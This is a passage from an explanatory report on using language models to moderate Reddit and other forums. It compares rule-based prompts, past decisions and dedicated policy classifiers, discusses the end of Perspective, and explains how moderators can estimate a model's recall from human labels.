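Language models had modest success in early tests that gave them the rules directly, an approach that would seem to avoid the problems of learning rules from labels. *Seeing Like an AI* (2024) summarises a test on nine subreddits in which a model given the rules passed 92% of acceptable posts but caught only 43% of violations. *Watch Your Language* (2023) extended the approach to 95 subreddits, and ChatGPT 3.5 correctly predicted 64% of the moderators' decisions.

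Kim and colleagues compared models given the rules with models trained on past decisions. They used 100 comments from each of 97 subreddits and averaged the results. One of the models was BERT, a small language model from 2018 that Price and colleagues also used.

| Model | Information about the forum | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | The forum's own past removals | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| BERT | Removals from 60 forums, mixed together | 0.73 | 0.80 |
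| ChatGPT | The forum's name | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| ChatGPT | The forum's name and rules | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| ChatGPT | None | 0.56 | 0.59 |

If half of the test comments had been removed, as in the dataset as a whole, a program that flagged every comment would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. ChatGPT's F1 with the rules was barely higher, although its AUROC shows that it could distinguish removed comments from others to some extent.

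Kim and colleagues suggest two reasons why the rules did not help on average. About 70% of violations are things like incivility and spam, which ChatGPT already recognises as unwelcome, and the official wording of more specific rules often doesn't show how moderators apply them. The text did help on some forums with unusual rules. In r/fantasyfootball, where users may not start threads about their own teams, ChatGPT's F1 rose from 0.32 to 0.48. A BERT model trained on that forum's removals reached 0.82.

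The comparison between the two ChatGPT prompts has weaknesses, however. When the prompt gave only the forum's name, ChatGPT had to predict whether moderators would delete a comment. When the prompt included the rules, ChatGPT had to decide whether the rules prohibited the comment, which is a different task because moderators don't always remove what the rules prohibit. Kim and colleagues don't say when they collected the rules through Reddit's interface, so ChatGPT may have read rules that moderators wrote after the removals. They also don't name the version of ChatGPT. The drop from 0.70 to 0.68 is therefore weak evidence that rules are useless to a language model, and it doesn't show whether rules would help the models of late 2026.

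BERT had an advantage too, because its training and test comments came from the same months and largely the same moderators. It could learn temporary habits, such as the one about Russians, that would raise its test score. A forum that trained a classifier today and used it for years could expect worse results.

None of these scores directly predicts performance on a live forum. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 20% of acceptable comments. If half the comments in a test set break the rules, 80% of its flags will be correct. If only 5% do, as might happen on a live forum, it will correctly flag 4% of all comments and wrongly flag 19%, so only about one flag in six will be correct.

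### Rules combined with past decisions

*PluRule* (Kachwala, Truong and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test built from 1,989 Reddit communities with 2,885 different rules in nine languages. A model reads a comment and must choose which rule it breaks or answer "none". Half of the comments are acceptable, so always answering "none" would be right 50% of the time. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model since overtaken by newer ones, reached 57.7% at best. Rules about civility were easier than rules specific to one community.

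Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, tested whether models apply rules better when they also receive precedents. They used two models, Jev and Laya, which accept written instructions but return only a choice or a score. Their main test covered the six communities with the most data in the PluRule benchmark. The largest was r/ChangeMyView, with 1,583 pairs of comments, each containing one that broke a rule and one treated as acceptable.

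With the full list of rules, Jev gave exactly the right answer for 52.7% of comments. When Mazzoni and Failla added the five most similar past comments from the same forum, with the decision on each, that share rose to 65.1%. Jev identified the broken rule in 62% of violations, up from 37%, while its accuracy on acceptable comments hardly changed. In the wider set of communities, where fewer close precedents were available, Jev improved only from 48.4% to 53.6%.

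Precedents did not help Laya in the six communities, where its accuracy fell slightly, from 38.1% to 36.7%. Precedents are useful only if a model can identify which features of the earlier case matter. If a moderator approved "You're a Marxist" because the other user had already called themselves a Marxist, a model that sees only the comment and the approval may generalize incorrectly.

The gain for Jev agrees with Chen and Zhang's finding that past decisions can guide moderation better than written rules. Using past decisions also brings back some of the problems of training on labels. Mazzoni and Failla warn that these decisions may reproduce a forum's old inconsistencies and biases. But a moderator can see which five decisions the system used and remove a bad one without training a new model.

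### Whether models follow the definition they are given

Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, tested how much a definition in the prompt controls a model's labels. They gave nine language models samples from five datasets of toxic or hateful comments. Sometimes the prompt contained the dataset's own definition, and sometimes one from elsewhere. The definitions from elsewhere ranged from narrow ones of hate speech to a broad one covering any disruptive behaviour in a game.

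The table shows the averages. The second column is the share of comments the models flagged minus the share with a positive label, in percentage points. "Confidence" is the number from 0 to 100 that the models gave with each answer.

| Definition in the prompt | Excess flags | Accuracy | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, from a Twitter dataset | −12.1 | 78.5% | 88.1 |
| Hate speech, from Fox News comments | −7.2 | 82.6% | 90.6 |
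| Toxicity, from the GameTox dataset | +0.5 | 79.6% | 86.5 |
| Offensive language | +5.1 | 81.9% | 89.1 |
| General toxicity | +8.8 | 81.1% | 85.0 |
| Disruptive behaviour in games | +13.1 | 76.4% | 88.5 |

The models flagged fewer comments under narrow definitions and more under broad ones, but the definitions seem to have left much of the models' default criteria for toxicity in place. Average accuracy was 82.0% with each dataset's own definition and 80.3% when the prompt only named the concept. Across prompts with definitions or examples, the models corrected 34.8% of the mistakes they had made without them, and 20.8% of the mistakes they had made with more than 90% confidence.

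Another measurement supports this interpretation. Casanova and colleagues asked each model to explain what makes content toxic, and used other programs to score how similar the explanation was to a dataset's definition. Within each dataset, models whose explanations were closer to the definition tended to label more accurately (a correlation of 0.41). This does not prove that the similarity caused the accuracy, but a forum could run the same check before choosing a model. For Rule 2, it could ask several models what makes a comment hostile and see which mention insults to politicians.

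A model that follows instructions more readily isn't always more accurate. Mistral Small, the most easily corrected of the nine models, started with 78% of its answers correct. It fixed up to 73.7% of its mistakes under one of the definitions, but it also changed up to 21.0% of its correct answers to wrong ones. At those rates, the gains and losses would each be about 16 percentage points, leaving its accuracy roughly unchanged.

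Some of the uncorrected "mistakes" may not have been the model's fault. The definition of hate speech from Fox News comments produced slightly higher accuracy than the datasets' own definitions. Casanova and colleagues suggest that the labels in some datasets may be closer to another definition than to the official one. This could happen if annotators relied on their own views, as workers given a one-sentence definition did in Röttger's experiment. A model that applied the official definition perfectly would then score badly.

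The nine models date from 2023 to early 2025, and stronger ones may follow definitions better. Readers are unlikely to be able to tell from confidence scores whether they do. The nine models' scores stayed between 85 and 91 whichever definition they received, because a model can give a high score to the match between a comment and a definition without any information about whether the forum meant to use that definition.

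### Models built to apply a written policy

Several developers have trained models to apply whatever policy they are given. OpenAI released two, called gpt-oss-safeguard, in October 2025. In OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025), the larger one labeled each text under several policies at once. It got every label right for 46.3% of texts, compared with 32.5% for the general model it was based on. This is a strict test, because a model that was 86% accurate on each of five unrelated policies would get all five right only 47% of the time.

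OpenAI has also observed that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform its gpt-oss-safeguard models. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends these models for developers who have too few examples to train such a classifier, or who care more about explanations than speed. Most forums have too few labelled violations of any single rule to train a good classifier, so a model of this kind may be their best option.

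Chakrabarti and colleagues trained their model, CoPE, on contradictory examples, in which the same comment breaks one policy and complies with another. A model that relied on a general idea of offensiveness would keep failing on these examples, so CoPE had to use the text of the policy. On the team's own toxicity test, CoPE had an F1 of 0.90, compared with 0.75 for GPT-4o, an older and far larger model. For harassment, CoPE's F1 was only 0.73. Two of the lead developers work for the company behind CoPE, and most of the test data are the team's own.

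The method requires policies that different readers apply in nearly the same way. Chakrabarti and colleagues also left out criteria that depend on the writer's intent. Most of Rule 2 could probably meet these conditions after some rewriting, since a policy can explicitly allow insults to senators. The forum would have to replace "excessively passive-aggressive" with a list of recognisable remarks.

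To find unclear wording, the team had a language model rephrase each policy without changing its meaning. A labelling tool based on GPT-4 then applied both versions to the same comments, and people reviewed the comments that received different labels. A forum could use this procedure to test a guideline before paying annotators. But it tests only whether one tool assigns the same labels under both versions, and two people might still disagree about how to apply either one. If the tool made the same mistake with both versions, the labels would match and nobody would review those comments.

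Other researchers combine written rules with training on past decisions. In *Asking for It*, Samory, Pamfile and colleagues (2026) trained small models on moderation records from Reddit and Lemmy, a similar site, and supplied the rules as text. The models could then handle rules and communities that were not in the training data. Jigsaw set a similar task in a 2025 contest, where entrants had to predict the probability that a Reddit comment broke a given rule (THEJOAI, *Jigsaw*). The slides in *Jigsaw 15th Solution* (s.konishi, 2025) list small versions of Qwen, a language model from China, as the usual choice among the leading teams.

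### The end of Perspective

Perspective will stop working after December 31, 2026. In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw says it is closing the service because AI has advanced and demand for a separate toxicity tool has fallen. It offers no help with moving to a replacement. Many sites and researchers will probably switch to language models and write their own definitions of toxicity into prompts, instead of relying on one learned from crowdworkers' labels.

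For a forum like r/ChangeMyView, a language model is mostly an improvement over Perspective. Moderators could not give Perspective a rule that insults to senators are acceptable, and it scored each comment without the one before it. With a language model, they can include both the rule and the thread in the prompt. If they decide that "Marxist" is an insult, they can add a sentence to the prompt the same day.

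Writing a good prompt takes some skill, though. In *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024) asked 37 non-programmers to build personal filters for YouTube comments in three ways: by labelling examples, writing keyword rules or writing a prompt. Prompts generally produced the best filters fastest, mainly because they caught more unwanted comments. But the filters often stopped improving within five minutes. Some participants then added misclassified comments to their prompts as examples, much as guideline writers add hard cases.

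Researchers lose more than forums do, because two teams that both used Perspective could compare their scores even if they disagreed with its idea of toxicity. If one team now asks a model about "rude" comments and another asks about "hostile" ones, their results may differ because of the wording of the question.

The old standard was not stable either, because Jigsaw updated the model without numbering the versions. Hartmann and colleagues describe how researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of texts for testing language models, with a later version. About 10,000 texts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, which reduced the number of toxic texts by 49%. The new scores also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a widely used toxicity test.

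Prompts can make this problem worse, since both the wording and the model can change. Hartmann and colleagues recommend models with downloadable weights and clear version numbers, and want researchers to publish their prompts and settings. They have also archived Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Future researchers can compare new tools with Perspective on those texts, but they cannot get Perspective scores for new texts.

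### Why a forum still needs human labels

Rewriting a prompt changes a model's output, but only people can show whether the new output matches what the forum wants. The errors may also be systematic. Yue and Vance found that language models mistake "you" for hostility, and a good agreement coefficient can hide this error.

Suppose a model applies Rule 2 to 10,000 comments and flags 600. Moderators check a random 200 of the flagged comments and find that 140 break the rule, so about 70% of the flags, or 420, are correct. To estimate how many violations the model missed, they also check 200 of the 9,400 unflagged comments and find four violations, or 2%. That suggests about 188 missed violations and a recall of 420 / (420 + 188), or 69%.

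This estimate is rough because it depends on a count of only four. The true rate among unflagged comments could plausibly be from 0.55% to 5%, which would put recall between 47% and 89%. Checking more unflagged comments would narrow the range. The moderators could also concentrate on comments the model almost flagged, as long as they record how likely each comment was to be chosen and adjust the estimate accordingly.

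At least two moderators should judge each of these comments without seeing the model's answer. They should decide whether the comment breaks the rule instead of ticking off its features, since Balagopalan and colleagues found that the two procedures give different labels. Alipour and colleagues found that models do worse at predicting decisions that human moderators dispute, and a single label would make every such case look like the model's mistake. If the moderators disagree about the Marxist comment as well, the forum can discuss what it wants the rule to mean before anyone edits the prompt.
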